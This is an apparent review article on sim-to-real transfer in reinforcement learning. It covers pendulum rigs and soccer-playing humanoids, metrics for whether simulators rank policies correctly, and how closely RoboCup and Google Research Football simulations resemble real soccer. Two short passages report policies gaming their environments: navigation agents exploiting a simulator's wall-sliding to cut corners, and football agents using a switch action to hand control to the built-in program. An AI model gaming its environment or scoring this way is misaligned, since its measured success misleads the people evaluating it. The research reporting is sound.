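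The first swing-up policy worked in the same kind of simulation but broke the cart's plastic wheel in less than two seconds. At one point the voltage went from −6.5 to 9.1 in two hundredths of a second, and the wheel slipped when the motor drove it the other way. Adding moderate noise to the simulated readings and commands produced the same violent voltage switching. Xu and Tran blame small errors in the model and the motor's physical limits, which the learning algorithm did not account for. The noise test suggests that training on perfect readings was also a large part of the problem.

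They then smoothed the commands and tried several kinds of domain randomization. In the version that worked, they varied three properties of the motor: its inertia, the torque it produces for a given current, and the voltage it generates as it turns. The variation grew from zero to 5 percent over the first 100 attempts. Varying four properties by up to 10 percent, or all of them by 10 percent, didn't produce a policy that worked on the rig.

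Of the swing-up policies Xu and Tran tested on the rig, only this one succeeded. Even with this policy, the real pole typically took between 15 and 40 seconds to go from hanging to standing steadily, while the simulated pole got close to upright in about two seconds. A policy trained with every property varied brought the simulated pole close to upright just as fast, and did so in all 100 trials under moderate noise. On the rig, the same policy swung the pole for 200 seconds without bringing it close to upright.

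Their simulated rewards were also a poor guide. In one set of trials, the policy with the best average reward, about −910, never got the pole near upright, while policies that succeeded every time averaged around −1,330. The reward penalized speed and movement away from the centre as well as distance from upright, so a policy could apparently score higher by moving little than by getting the pole upright.

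A harder test in simulation was more informative. Under severe noise, the policy that later worked on the rig still got the pole close to upright in all 100 trials, while the others did so in at most 88. But only one policy succeeded on the rig, and it differed from the others in which properties varied, how much and for how long. Xu and Tran couldn't rerun its training with one ingredient removed, so it is unclear which difference mattered. Their work shows that zero-shot swing-up is possible on this rig, but the changes didn't close a large gap in speed.

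### When the delay keeps changing

Böhm, Pounds and Chapman (2025), in *Low-cost Real-world Implementation of the Swing-up Pendulum for Deep Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, built a rig to study delay. Instead of a cart, it has a hobby servo that turns a 40-centimetre arm, and the pendulum swings from the end. The learning program runs on a separate computer that receives readings and sends commands over Wi-Fi. The pendulum keeps moving during this exchange, and how far it moves before a command arrives varies.

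In a simulation without delay, two standard algorithms, DQN and TD3, learned to swing the pendulum up and hold it there. Böhm and colleagues then let the simulated pendulum keep moving for a random 0, 5 or 10 milliseconds after each reading. Neither algorithm could solve this version. They also failed when trained directly on the real pendulum, although the researchers had to cut the TD3 tests short after two of the three runs ended with a broken servo.

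The failure is striking because the change in the simulation was small. The delay may not have been the only cause, because the new version also took an action every 30 to 40 milliseconds instead of every 60. Still, the new version reproduced a failure that did not appear in the simulation without the delay.

To deal with the delay, Böhm and colleagues added a memory, a network that summarizes all the readings since the start of the attempt and passes the summary to the learning algorithm. With this addition, DQN learned on the real rig to swing the pendulum up in 1.4 seconds and keep it upright. The prediction formula suggests that a memory would help, because a single old reading isn't enough to work out where the pendulum is now. Of the omissions in these studies, delay is the one where a better simulation helped least by itself. The simulation exposed the problem, but the policy also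 needed a memory to deal with it.

In *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues (2026) had a simulation-trained agent play Atari games through a camera and an emulated keyboard. They found that sensing and acting through real equipment can cause a large gap between simulation and reality, even when there is nothing to balance.

Böhm and colleagues trained their successful policy on the real hardware, so their work doesn't show that a policy trained in a simulation with delays would have worked on the hardware. Even on the same rig, a policy trained with one make of servo didn't work with the two other makes they tried, which had different resolutions and holding torques.

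## Does success in simulation predict success on a soccer robot?

On the laboratory rigs, policies with similar scores in simulation sometimes behaved very differently when balancing a real pole. A soccer robot has many more joints than a rig, and it has to hit a ball. Several teams have now published scores for the same skill in simulation and on a robot, so we can check whether the robot succeeds about as often as its simulated counterpart, and whether the policy that does best in simulation also does best on the robot. A simulation can predict either of these correctly and get the other wrong.

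### The size of DeepMind's gap

Haarnoja and colleagues gave their small humanoid ten seconds to get up from the floor and score. The policy scored in 35 of 50 attempts in simulation and 29 of 50 on the robot, a drop of 12 percentage points. The robot got up and kicked the ball every time. It first touched the ball after 4.7 seconds on average, compared with 4.6 in simulation, so the drop in scoring must come from the kick or what happened after it.

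Fifty attempts are too few to tell how large the gap really is. For success rates p₁ and p₂, each from n attempts, an approximate 95 percent confidence interval for the difference is

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 √{[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n}

With success rates of 0.70 in simulation and 0.58 on the robot, and 50 attempts each, the difference is 12 ± 19 points. The robot's true success rate might be anywhere from 31 points lower than the simulated rate to 7 points higher. More simulated attempts would help only a little, because even if the team knew the simulated rate exactly, 50 attempts on the robot would leave a margin of about 14 points either way. Cutting that margin to 5 points would take roughly 375 attempts on the robot.

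The team also measured four movements separately, and compared them with scripted movements available for the same robot:

| Movement | Learned, in simulation | Learned, on the robot | Scripted, on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking speed | 0.51 m/s | 0.57 m/s | 0.20 m/s |
| Turning speed | 3.19 rad/s | 2.85 rad/s | 0.71 rad/s |
| Time to get up | 0.73 s | 0.93 s | 2.52 s |
| Ball speed from a standing kick | 2.12 m/s | 2.02 m/s | 2.07 m/s |

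The robot walked faster than in simulation, but it turned more slowly, took longer to get up and kicked slightly less hard. By the team's standard errors, only the difference in walking is clearly too large to be chance. The simulation was easily accurate enough to show that the learned walk, turn and get-up would beat the scripted ones. It wasn't accurate enough to show which standing kick was harder, because the three kick speeds are within 0.1 metres per second of one another.

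### What counts as a successful kick

SoccerBot, the system built by Shao and colleagues, appears to have a much smaller gap. One policy makes a Unitree G1 move, dribble, trap the ball or kick it on command. With a ball lying nearby, its kicks succeeded 98.6 percent of the time in simulation and 95 percent on the robot. The rates were 87.0 and 85 percent with a ball further away, 72.9 and 70 percent with a ball rolling towards the robot, and 83.9 and 80 percent when the target was at a wide angle. The average drop was about 3 percentage points.

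The simulation and robot percentages measure different things. In simulation, the ball had to leave in roughly the right direction at roughly the right speed, and the robot had to keep its balance. On the real robot, the team judged only the direction. A kick that sent the ball the right way but far too fast could fail in simulation and pass on the robot. The robot's percentages are all multiples of five, as they would be if it made 20 kicks of each type. In that case, one kick would change a percentage by five points, which is more than the average drop.

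The team's other measurements, from 20 robot trials of each skill, show much larger differences:

| Skill | Measure | Simulation | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kicking | Error in ball speed | 8% | 47% |
| Kicking | Error in direction | 4.1° | 10.4° |
| Dribbling | Error in ball speed | 9% | 30% |
| Dribbling | Error in direction | 3.8° | 16.5° |
| Dribbling | Time to respond to a new command | 1.2 s | 2.4 s |
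| Trapping | Time to stop the ball | 0.8 s | 1.8 s |
| Trapping | Distance the ball rolls after contact | 0.31 m | 1.07 m |
| Moving | Error in the robot's speed | 19% | 22% |
| Moving | Error in direction | 5.9° | 13.7° |

The robot controlled its own speed almost as well as in simulation, but it had much more trouble with the ball, which it kicked faster than commanded. The simulated figures come from what the team calls a sibling policy, so a difference between the two policies might explain part of the gap.

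How much these errors matter depends on the task. If the goal is two metres wide and five metres away, an error of 4.1 degrees moves a centrally aimed shot by 36 centimetres, and an error of 10.4 degrees moves it by 92 centimetres, just inside the post. Many of these shots would still go in, and extra speed would do no harm. But a pass that is 50% faster than intended could run past a teammate, and an opponent has a good chance of reaching a trapped ball that rolls a metre away. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a survey, notes more generally that two policies with the same success rate can differ in robustness, and that some kinds of failure are much more serious than others.

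### A wrong number or a wrong kind of model

Shao and colleagues looked for the cause by testing the ball. When they dropped it, it rebounded at 0.654 of its landing speed, well inside the range of 0.45 to 0.85 used in training. When they rolled it, it slowed by 0.100 metres per second every second, just inside the range of 0.097 to 0.167 for the simulated balls in training.

The rolling result doesn't explain what happened with trapped balls. A ball rolling freely to a stop travels v²/2a, where v is its starting speed and a is its deceleration. At the same starting speed, the real ball would roll at most 1.67 times as far as any ball in training, but the trapped ball rolled about 3.5 times as far as it did in simulation.

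The team suspects that the simulated ball is too rigid. A real inflated ball flattens when the foot hits it, which changes how long the two stay in contact and how hard the foot pushes. Changing the simulated ball's friction, bounce or mass does not make it flatten.

A simulator has a parameter error when its settings are wrong, and a model error when its equations leave out something that happens in the real machine. System identification can correct a parameter error by finding settings that make the simulation closely match recordings from the real robot, but a model error leaves a large mismatch whatever settings the engineer picks. Domain randomization can also protect against a parameter error, as long as the range includes the right value. However, if the simulator treats the ball as rigid, randomizing its settings gives the policy no practice with a ball that flattens.

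A rough calculation supports the team's suspicion. When a foot with effective mass M, moving at speed u, hits a stationary rigid ball of mass m, the ball leaves at

v = (1 + e) · u · M/(M + m)

where e is the bounciness of the contact. Raising e from 0.45 to 0.85, the full range for the ball in training, makes the kick 28 percent faster. The average speed error on the robot was 47 percent. Even a policy that had prepared for the deadest ball in training and met the liveliest one shouldn't be that far out. But a foot that swings faster on the robot than in simulation would also produce fast kicks, so the rigid ball may not be the only cause.

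Kong and colleagues doubled their robot's goals on grass by fitting the simulated ball's friction, bounce and damping to a real ball, so much of the simulation's error was in those parameters. Their robot only had to get the ball into a goal, which depends mostly on direction, so the task may have been less sensitive to whatever the simulated ball left out.

Adjusting a parameter can sometimes make up for missing physics. An engineer could change the bounciness between foot and ball until SoccerBot's simulated kicks were as fast as the real ones, but a value that suits a hard kick might be wrong for gently trapping the ball. The SoccerBot team suggests simulating a contact that yields under force, or training the policy further on the real robot.

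### Other humanoids, and one that failed

In *DAVIS* (2026), Jin, Huo and colleagues trained a humanoid, the Noetix E1, to take penalty kicks using only a head-mounted depth camera, which measures how far away things are. *HierKick* (2026) describes another vision-guided kicking robot. The table compares these projects with the earlier ones, but it can't be used to rank the robots because each team defined its task differently.

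| Project | How the robot located the ball | Success in simulation | Success on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haarnoja and colleagues | Motion capture | 70% | 58% |
| Shao and colleagues | Motion capture | 73–99%, by type of kick | 70–95%, direction only |
| Kong and colleagues | Onboard depth camera and lidar | 99.7% | 83% |
| Wang and colleagues | Onboard camera | About 90% near the goal | 80–90% near the goal |
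| Jin and colleagues | Onboard depth camera | 56–96%, by difficulty | 55–68%, by difficulty |
| *HierKick* | Vision | 95.2% | 80.0% |

Motion capture makes the test easier because it gives the ball's position almost exactly, so the gap in those two projects comes mainly from the robot's body and the ball. A robot that uses its own camera also has to deal with blurred, late or missing sightings. Wang and colleagues still report one of the smaller gaps, probably because they trained the policy with a simulated camera that made realistic errors.

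A Tsinghua University team also used their policy as part of the software that won RoboCup's 2025 league for adult-size humanoids and the 2025 World Humanoid Robot Games. The team scored 76 goals and conceded 11. The rules banned sensors that exceed human senses, including lidar (which measures distances with a laser), so they would not have allowed the equipment on Kong's robot. Winning real matches is good evidence that the kicking worked outside the laboratory, although the rest of the team's software also contributed to the wins.

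The individual comparisons are inexact. Wang's team ran 8,192 simulated tests but only ten robot tests for each ball position, and a robot that scores nine times out of ten could have a true success rate anywhere from about 55 percent to nearly 100. The robot did better than the simulation with rolling balls, but the real balls were easier to catch because they slowed down, while the simulated ones kept a constant speed.

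Kong and colleagues' test on the real robot was probably also easier than their test in simulation, yet the robot did clearly worse. In simulation, the ball could lie up to three metres in front of the robot, and the policy scored in 99.66 percent of 5,000 attempts. In the real test, the ball lay in one of three places, all within about a metre.

Jin and colleagues report that 85 percent of simulated penalty kicks succeeded. The real robot scored on 87 of 147 kicks, or 59 percent, but a larger share of its kicks were difficult. With the same mix of difficulties, 79 percent of the simulated kicks would have succeeded, which reduces the gap from 26 points to about 20. From simulation to the real robot, success fell from 95 to 68 percent on easy kicks and from 96 to 57 percent on medium ones, but hardly changed on hard ones (56 and 55 percent). The team thinks imperfectly simulated depth images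 still limit the robot's accuracy.

Jin's team also tested dribbling around a line of poles. The policy succeeded in 65 percent of simulated attempts and in 17 of 28 attempts (61 percent) on the robot. In simulation, it had to pass every waypoint in order while following a fixed series of commands. The real robot only had to stay upright and finish with the ball near the target, and a person steered it with a joystick. Because the tests differed, the similar success rates are weak evidence that the policy transfers well.

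*HierKick* also tested its policy in a second simulator, where success fell from 95.2 to 89.8 percent. This was about a third of the total drop to 80.0 percent on the robot. The second simulator revealed part of the drop early, but its result was still 9.8 percentage points too high. *HierKick* attributes the remaining gap to causes such as friction with the turf and the way the ball rebounds.

A policy can also fail to transfer at all. In *Sim2Real Reinforcement Learning for Soccer skills*, a University of Toronto thesis, Spraggett (2023) trained a 50-centimetre humanoid called Bez to kick, walk and jump. In simulation, the learned kick sent the ball at 1.3 metres per second and was accurate nine times out of ten, compared with 0.3 metres per second and four out of ten for the robot's previous method. The learned walk was ten times as fast as the old one. But the robot fell in a fifth of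 attempts with each learned skill, and never fell with the old methods.

Spraggett retrained the policies with random noise in all the simulation's physical settings and sensor readings, but they still did not transfer to the real robot. The thesis attributes this to large differences between the training and testing environments, but does not identify which ones mattered. It suggests smoothing the policy's commands in future work, as Haarnoja's team had done. Spraggett also thought some of the learned movements were unnatural and unlikely to work elsewhere without retuning.

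Failures like this one are probably underreported, because a team whose robot falls over has less reason to publish. The typical gap of 3 to 20 points comes from projects in which transfer worked well enough to report, so it is a poor estimate of the gap a new team will see the first time it puts a policy on a robot.

### Predicting which policy is better

Someone who only wants to choose between policies may not care about the gap between simulated and real success rates. If three policies succeed in 90, 80 and 70 percent of simulated attempts, and in 45, 40 and 35 percent of real ones, each simulated rate is twice the real one, but the simulation still ranks the policies correctly.

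Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, proposed measuring this with the ordinary correlation between the two sets of scores. They called it the sim-to-real correlation coefficient:

ρ = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)² · Σᵢ (yᵢ − ȳ)²]

Here xᵢ is policy i's score in simulation, yᵢ is its score on the robot, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages. A value of 1 means the points lie on a rising straight line, as in the example above. A value near 0 means a higher simulated score gives little reason to expect a higher real one.

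They trained nine policies to drive a small wheeled robot to a given point, then tested each one in a room with cardboard obstacles and in a 3D scan of the same room. The real runs took 40.5 hours, while the simulated ones took less than a minute. With settings close to those of a public navigation contest from 2019, the correlation between success in simulation and success on the robot was only 0.18. Nearly all the policies succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their success rates on the robot varied widely.

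One reason was that an agent in the simulator slid along a wall when it drove into one, and the policies learned to use this to cut corners. On the real robot, bump sensors forced a stop. The score for efficient routes made the problem worse, because it measured each slide as a straight line even when that line went through the wall.

Three policies scored 0.80 or 0.81 for efficiency in simulation under the contest settings, so they would have looked equally good in the contest. On the robot they scored 0.74, 0.61 and 0.58. The policy that scored 0.74 had trained without sliding, and the other two had trained with it. When Kadian and colleagues switched sliding off for the simulated test, the policies scored 0.70, 0.64 and 0.44, the same order as on the robot.

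Across all nine policies, this change raised the correlation for success to 0.844. When the team ranked the policies by efficiency, the number of pairs in the wrong order fell from 9 to 5 out of 36. The team had tried 22 combinations of sliding and movement noise and picked the best one for these nine policies, so the correlation would probably be somewhat lower for new policies. The best combination had no movement noise, which suggests that the noise the team had borrowed from earlier measurements didn't match their robot.

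### Newer tests of rankings

Researchers have since applied the idea to robot arms. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, which introduced a set of simulated tests called SIMPLER, found a strong correlation between performance in simulation and on real robots over more than 1,500 paired evaluations. But *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) points out that correlation can be unstable when the policies do about equally well on the robot, and that it doesn't directly measure whether the simulation ranks them in the right order.

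Many teams therefore also report the mean maximum rank violation. *SimFoundry* (2026) explains the measure: for each policy, find the others that the simulation ranks on the wrong side of it, take the largest real difference in score among those pairs, and average the results over all the policies:

MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ |yᵢ − yⱼ| · wᵢⱼ

where wᵢⱼ is 1 if the simulation puts policies i and j in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. Suppose three policies succeed in 60, 55 and 20 percent of real attempts. A simulation that swaps only the first two has a violation of (5 + 5 + 0)/3, or about 3 points. One that reverses the whole order has a violation of about 38 points.

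Hickok (2026) ran five policies on a cheap robot arm and in a detailed simulation of it, using the same 45 arrangements of objects, in *SO-101 Bench*. None of the policies had trained on real data from that set-up. Their success rates were 84, 67, 56, 49 and 24 percent in simulation and 64, 53, 24, 18 and 16 percent on the real arm. The policies ranked in the same order in both, which would happen by chance once in 120 times if the simulation had no predictive value.

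The perfect match was partly luck, since the last two policies were only one success apart on the real arm. The simulation also overestimated success by amounts ranging from 9 to 31 points, so subtracting a fixed amount would not correct it. Hickok attributes much of the robot's trouble with one group of tasks to a plastic bin that was far lighter than its simulated version and easier to knock out of place. That is an error in a simulation parameter, the bin's mass, and weighing the real bin would reveal it.

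Simulations can also underestimate real success. In *DREAM* (2026), simulated success was usually 7 to 14 points below real success, but the simulation ranked three policies correctly on both tasks. With only three policies, a random order would be right one time in six.

A simulator that predicts real results well in one setting may not do so in another. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 with real results for picking up objects, but much less certain correlations for opening and closing things. Hickok cites a later test of SIMPLER, with new policies and 1,115 real attempts across three simulators, in which its ranking agreed only weakly with the real robot's. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) found a correlation of −0.475 between a standard simulated benchmark and real robots, so higher simulated scores tended to go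 with lower real ones. Making the simulated tests more like the real ones raised the correlation to 0.895.

Using the wrong kind of model can also make rankings unreliable. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) tested policies for handling a rope and pushing a T-shaped block. Results in NVIDIA's Isaac Lab simulator had a correlation with real results of 0.649 for the block but only 0.237 for the rope, which bends in ways that are hard to simulate. The researchers' own simulator, designed for soft objects, also tracked the effect of training time. On one task, simulated and real success both peaked after 5,000 training steps and had fallen sharply by 7,000, so the simulation could help someone decide when to stop training.

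None of these ranking tests involved soccer. SoccerBot's simulation correctly ranked the four types of kick by difficulty, but it tested only one policy, so it didn't compare policies. Shao's and Jin's teams compared rival training methods only in simulation, then ran their preferred method on the robot. The closest thing to a ranking test in soccer is WisTex United's small comparison of two near-goal policies. Against a goalkeeper, the policy that did better in simulation did worse on the robot.

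A proper test for soccer looks feasible. Hickok needed 225 real attempts to compare five policies, and Jin's team took 147 penalty kicks with one policy.

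## How much of soccer is in simulated soccer?

How closely a simulation resembles human soccer depends on which parts of the game its designers kept, however well it predicts a soccer robot. The designers of RoboCup's 2D league kept team play but left out the players' bodies, while the 3D league's designers spent years trying to include both. Google Research Football has most of the rules of soccer, but its players act using video-game moves.

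### Circles on a flat pitch

According to *On the Progress of Soccer Simulation Leagues* (Akiyama, Dorer and Lau, 2015), the 2D league's designers reduced the players and the ball to circles so that teams would concentrate on teamwork. Each side has eleven players and a coach program that can watch the whole field and send advice.

The simulation runs in steps of a tenth of a second. According to the league's manual, the RoboCup Soccer Simulator's *Soccer Server*, each player gets one main command per step. A dash speeds the player up, a turn changes its direction, and a kick works only when the ball is within about 70 centimetres. A tackle can reach a ball two metres ahead, but it may fail, and either way the player can't move for the next second. Only the goalkeeper can catch. Newer versions let a program drive a player's left and right legs separately, although the equations for this come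 from a two-wheeled robot.

These players are fast. A default player dashing at full power gains 0.6 metres per step of speed, and keeps 40 percent of its speed from one step to the next. Leaving out the noise that the simulator adds, its speed settles where

v = 0.4v + 0.6

so v is one metre per step, or 10 metres per second. That is about the average pace of a world-class 100-metre sprinter, and the player reaches it in half a second.

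Stamina keeps players from running like this throughout. Dashing at full power uses 100 units per step. A fresh player has 8,000 units and recovers at most 45 per step, so a sprint can last about 15 seconds. Since 2009 the simulator has also capped how much a player can recover in a half, at 130,600 units by default. With the initial 8,000, that is enough for full-power dashing during about 46 percent of a half, which lasts 3,000 steps or five minutes. Everything resets for the second half. Players have to ration their effort, as people do, but they never start a half tired or carry fatigue from one match to the next over a season.

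A player's field of view is 60, 120 or 180 degrees wide. The narrowest view refreshes at every step and the widest only at every third step. The distances a player sees are off by less than a metre for objects within 10 metres and by up to about 10 metres for objects 100 metres away. Players can turn their heads without turning their bodies. They can also shout messages of up to ten characters, which teammates and opponents can hear from up to 50 metres away. The league probably resembles human soccer most in that a player has to look around, remember what it saw and guess the rest.

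The flat pitch is a bigger departure than it may seem, because it rules out headers, crosses and any pass over an opponent's head. A ball at top speed moves three metres in the first step and keeps 94 percent of its speed after each one, so after n steps it has travelled

50(1 − 0.94ⁿ) metres

In the 2D simulation league, the ball takes about 15 steps, or a second and a half, to travel 30 metres. A defender who reacts at once and already faces the right way can run about 14 metres in that time. A human passer can lift the ball over such a defender, but a 2D player needs a clear lane along the ground. Good positioning may therefore depend more on open lanes in the 2D league than in human soccer.

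The simulator also treats contact crudely. It checks for overlap only at the end of each step, so a fast ball can pass through a player. When two players overlap, it moves them apart and sends them back at a tenth of their speed. Players can't be injured, but they can foul on purpose, which makes a tackle more likely to succeed but risks a yellow or red card. Akiyama and colleagues explain that whether the referee detects such a foul depends only on a probability.

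An automated referee applies the offside rule, the back-pass rule and most others. According to the RoboCup Soccer Simulator's *Overview*, a human judges fouls such as obstruction because they concern the players' intentions. The human referee also watches for teams that surround the ball or pack the goal, and for goalkeepers who repeatedly kick and catch the ball to carry it safely around the penalty area. The league therefore kept some of soccer's refereeing judgement, but outside the simulation. It dropped other parts of the game for convenience, such as having players walk back after a goal. They have five seconds to teleport to their own half instead.

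### What a body cost the 3D league

The 3D league's first players were spheres, eleven a side. When humanoids replaced them in 2007, the simulator could handle only four at once, so matches became two against two. That year, teams worked mostly on walking, and coordination mattered less. The league adopted the simulated Nao in 2008 and increased team size in stages, from three a side to eleven in 2012. Team size has since dropped to seven because of the new simulator.

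Unlike a player in the 2D league, a simulated Nao has 22 joints to control and may fall if it turns too sharply. Its team then plays on without it until it gets up. The ball can also leave the ground, which it can't do in the 2D league.

More realistic bodies didn't make the whole game more realistic. Players in the flat league had been getting tired since 1998, yet in 2015 Akiyama and colleagues still listed energy use and overheating motors among the suggestions for making 3D robots more realistic. The simulated Naos also had slightly stronger motors than real ones, which allowed them to run. Humboldt University of Berlin's *SimSpark/SoccerServer RCSS as used for RoboNewbie* explains that the older simulator treated bodies as rigid parts. A collision could knock a robot over, but it couldn't strain a joint or leave the robot limping.

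### Soccer by video-game controls

*Google Research Football* (Kurach, Raichuk and colleagues, 2019) gives its agent 19 actions. Eight move the player in different directions, four kick the ball (a short, long or high pass, or a shot), and the rest include sprinting, dribbling and slide tackling.

The game has corners, penalties, handballs, offside, and yellow and red cards. Players get tired, especially when they sprint, and differ in speed and accuracy, although both teams have the same set of players. By default, a match lasts five minutes and the same shot can have different outcomes. Players can also make high passes, which are hard to intercept in flight and which the 2D league lacks.

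The agent sees the game much more easily than a 2D player does, because its usual inputs include the position of every player on the pitch and it never has to turn to look. By default, it controls only one player at a time, while a program with hand-written rules moves the teammates. Kurach and colleagues tried letting the agent switch players while defending, but removed the action because the policies used it to hand control back to the built-in program.

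*A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) describes the result as a realistic football simulation. That description fits the rules and the range of passes, but it is much less accurate about what a player sees and how a team works when one agent controls whoever has the ball.

| | 2D league | 3D league with simulated Naos | Google Research Football |
|---|---|---|---|
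| What the program controls | Dashes, turns and kicks | Joints | 19 video-game actions |
| What it observes | A noisy, partial view | A limited field of view | Every player's position |
| Ball in the air | No | Yes | Yes |
| Program must keep its balance | No | Yes | No |
| Tiredness | Within each half | Only proposed in 2015 | Within a match |

### Comparing trained agents with professional teams

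Each simulator is enough like soccer that people ask whether its teams play like human ones. Scott, Fujii and Onishi (2021) tested this with Google Research Football in *How does AI play football?*. They trained agents against the game's easy, medium and hard opponents and saved each at five stages, giving 15 agents. They then rated each agent's skill from the results of 50 round-robin tournaments, or 5,250 matches. Surprisingly, the three highest-rated agents had all trained against the easy opponent.

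Scott and colleagues bought records of five 2019 matches between three leading teams in Japan's J1 League as their human data. They compared passing because it depends less on physical ability than most other parts of the game. They left out total passes and shots because the simulated matches were much shorter.

They turned each team's passes into a network in which two players are close if they often pass to each other. One of their measures, betweenness, shows how often a player links teammates who don't pass to each other directly:

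B(v) = Σ_{s≠v} Σ_{t≠v} σ_st(v) / σ_st

Here σ_st is the number of shortest routes from player s to t, and σ_st(v) is the number of those that go through v. Closeness measures how easily the ball can get from one player to all the others. PageRank roughly estimates how likely a player is to have the ball after many passes.

Scott and colleagues drew 500 passes at random from each team's matches, built a network from them, and repeated this 50 times. They did the same for the best and worst agents. The best agent was much closer to the Japanese teams than the worst agent was on three of the six measures: average betweenness, the spread of betweenness across the team, and the spread of closeness. The other three measures did not show this pattern, partly because even the worst agent overlapped with the human teams on some of them.

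Among all 15 agents, higher-rated ones took more shots (a correlation of 0.77). The strongest correlation, −0.91, was between an agent's rating and the lowest PageRank in its team. Scott and colleagues think that the player with the lowest PageRank was usually the goalkeeper, and that the agents had learned to keep the ball away from their own goal.

The built-in program decided where most of an agent's teammates stood, so each passing network partly reflects rules that people wrote. But the best and worst agents both had this help, so the difference between them must come mostly from learning. The comparison is still narrow, since it covers two agents and three human teams, and the researchers judged the similarity by looking at plots. Drawing passes 50 times from the same few matches can't show how much a team's style varies over a season.

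They also seem to have interpreted the spread in betweenness backwards. Following earlier work, they took a large spread as a sign that passing was balanced rather than dependent on one player. But if all eleven players pass equally often to one another, the shortest route between any two is a direct pass, so everyone's betweenness is zero and there is no spread. If every pass goes to or from one midfielder, that player is on all 90 routes between the other ten, nobody else is on any, and the spread is large. The best agent may well have resembled the Japanese teams on this measure, but that isn't good evidence that its passing was balanced.

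### Counting throw-ins and corners

An earlier comparison used the 2D league. Researchers in Portugal ran a program that detects events such as passes and corners, then compared the final statistics of simulated and human matches. They used the Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether the figures in one set tend to be higher than those in the other.

Successful passes were the most common event in both games. Throw-ins were the most common stoppage in both, at 59.8 percent in human matches and 74.1 percent in simulated ones, and corners were the least common, at 13.7 and 10.3 percent. The games also differed in how often set pieces occurred and in what happened just before a goal. The group studied the subject again in *Human versus Virtual Robotics Soccer* (Reis, Abreu and colleagues, 2012).

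The fact that passes come first in both games is weak evidence that the games are similar, since almost any team game played with a ball on a large field would give the same result. The difference in what happens before goals matters more, because it concerns how teams score. One would also expect the 2D game's lack of height to affect scoring, since teams can't score from a header or a high cross.

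The 2D league's organizers have also adjusted it over the years, partly to improve the play. They increased kicking power in 2000 to speed up the game and added the tackle in 2002 because dribblers had become too hard to stop. They reduced the goalkeeper's reach in 2008 and capped stamina in 2009. Some of the resemblance between 2D matches and human ones could therefore come from the organizers' choices, and different simulator settings might produce quite different tactics.

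### Whether tactics carry over

Scott and colleagues explain that simulators are useful for developing tactics because top clubs have little room to experiment and nobody can replay a league match with one thing changed. In a simulator, a researcher can play the same fixture thousands of times with two different formations. The result is useful to a human coach only if the features missing from the simulator don't affect the choice. A 2D match might help a coach compare two ways of pressing a team that passes along the ground, but it can't help a coach decide whether to play a tall striker.

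*Analysis of Tactical Concepts of Soccer by Computer Simulation* (da Silva, 2015), a doctoral thesis from Rio de Janeiro, used simulation to help analyse human soccer. It compared a model that divides the game into two states, presumably attack and defence, with one that uses four. Soccer specialists checked the algorithms, and da Silva concluded that four states describe the game's tactics better. This conclusion depends on the specialists' judgement as well as the simulation, and it doesn't show that a team would win more matches by using the four-state model.

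The stated ultimate goal of *Boosting Studies of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning on Google Research Football Environment* (2023) is to benefit real sport. The paper provides two tools for analysing soccer matches, trained policies and an online leaderboard, so that researchers can study how simulated teams play as well as whether they win.

There is better evidence that tactics carry over to physical robots. Akiyama and colleagues report that teams in other RoboCup leagues have used the simulation leagues' methods for deciding where players should stand. They also list several groups that started in simulation and later won physical leagues. These groups were good at programming robots in general, so their wins don't prove that the simulated tactics helped. The reuse of positioning methods is more direct evidence, and it fits the case for abstract simulation, since a position on the pitch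 means much the same whether the player is a circle or a robot.

*UT Austin Villa Finishes Strong at RoboCup 2026* (Irving, 2026) describes how the University of Texas team's physical robots kept trying to pass from indirect free kicks when they had no teammates on the field. The team thought more testing in simulation would have saved a lot of debugging time. Even a simulation with circles for players could have exposed the passing error. The team also found that its striker took so long to line up a shot that defenders could block it. A simulator would need realistic turning and kicking times to reveal that problem.

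### Real robots and the aim for 2050

Physical robots have real bodies and a real ball, but for most of RoboCup's history their matches have involved less team play than simulated ones. The first humanoids in the competition only took penalties. Scientific American's *Human-Free Kick* (2002) describes a striker approaching the ball "step by agonizingly slow step" and nudging it just over the line. By 2014, Nao robots played five a side on a pitch of about six metres by nine. Robohub's *In praise of robot football* describes them as waddling, with the ball never leaving the ground, but also as passing, positioning themselves and defending like people.

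RoboCup changes the rules of soccer so that robots can play it. In 2026 it divided humanoids into three size classes, and the Texas team played three against three, with a goalkeeper and two strikers. Even so, the team's robots had trouble finding the ball and working out their own positions on a pitch larger than the one the team had practised on.

*A Competition Changed by Humanoids and Physical AI* (Nakagawa, 2026), a report in Japanese by a long-time RoboCup organizer, describes the growing use of automated refereeing. Overhead cameras help decide whether the ball has crossed a line, and a computer sends kick-offs and stoppages to the robots. Saklani, in *Move over, Messi! Robot footballers thrill crowds*, reports that the robots choose their own actions and people only pass on the referee's commands. The robots receive the referee's decision as data, so they don't have to hear a whistle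 and work out what it was for, as human players do.

Other parts of the game are coming back. According to B-Human's *Photo gallery* (2026), matches in the humanoid league used the same type of ball as the FIFA World Cup, and one picture shows a robot kicking it into the air. Contact also decides matches now, sometimes in odd ways. In the final of the large division, Nakagawa watched a robot come forward to score after fouls and other problems had taken every opponent off the field.

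On 5 July 2026, after the official competition in Incheon, South Korea, B-Human beat another German team, HTWK Robots, 4–0 in an exhibition. The RoboCup Federation's *While the World Watches Soccer, Robots Made History in Incheon* (2026) calls it the first full eleven-against-eleven match between physical humanoids, but Nakagawa, who was there, counted ten robots against nine. DFKI, the research centre that runs B-Human with the University of Bremen, says the match lasted one half on a much larger field than usual and that B-Human's passing gave it an advantage. According to Electronics For You's *RoboCup Advances Autonomous Robot Football*, the robots were 95 centimetres tall and the pitch was scaled to suit them.

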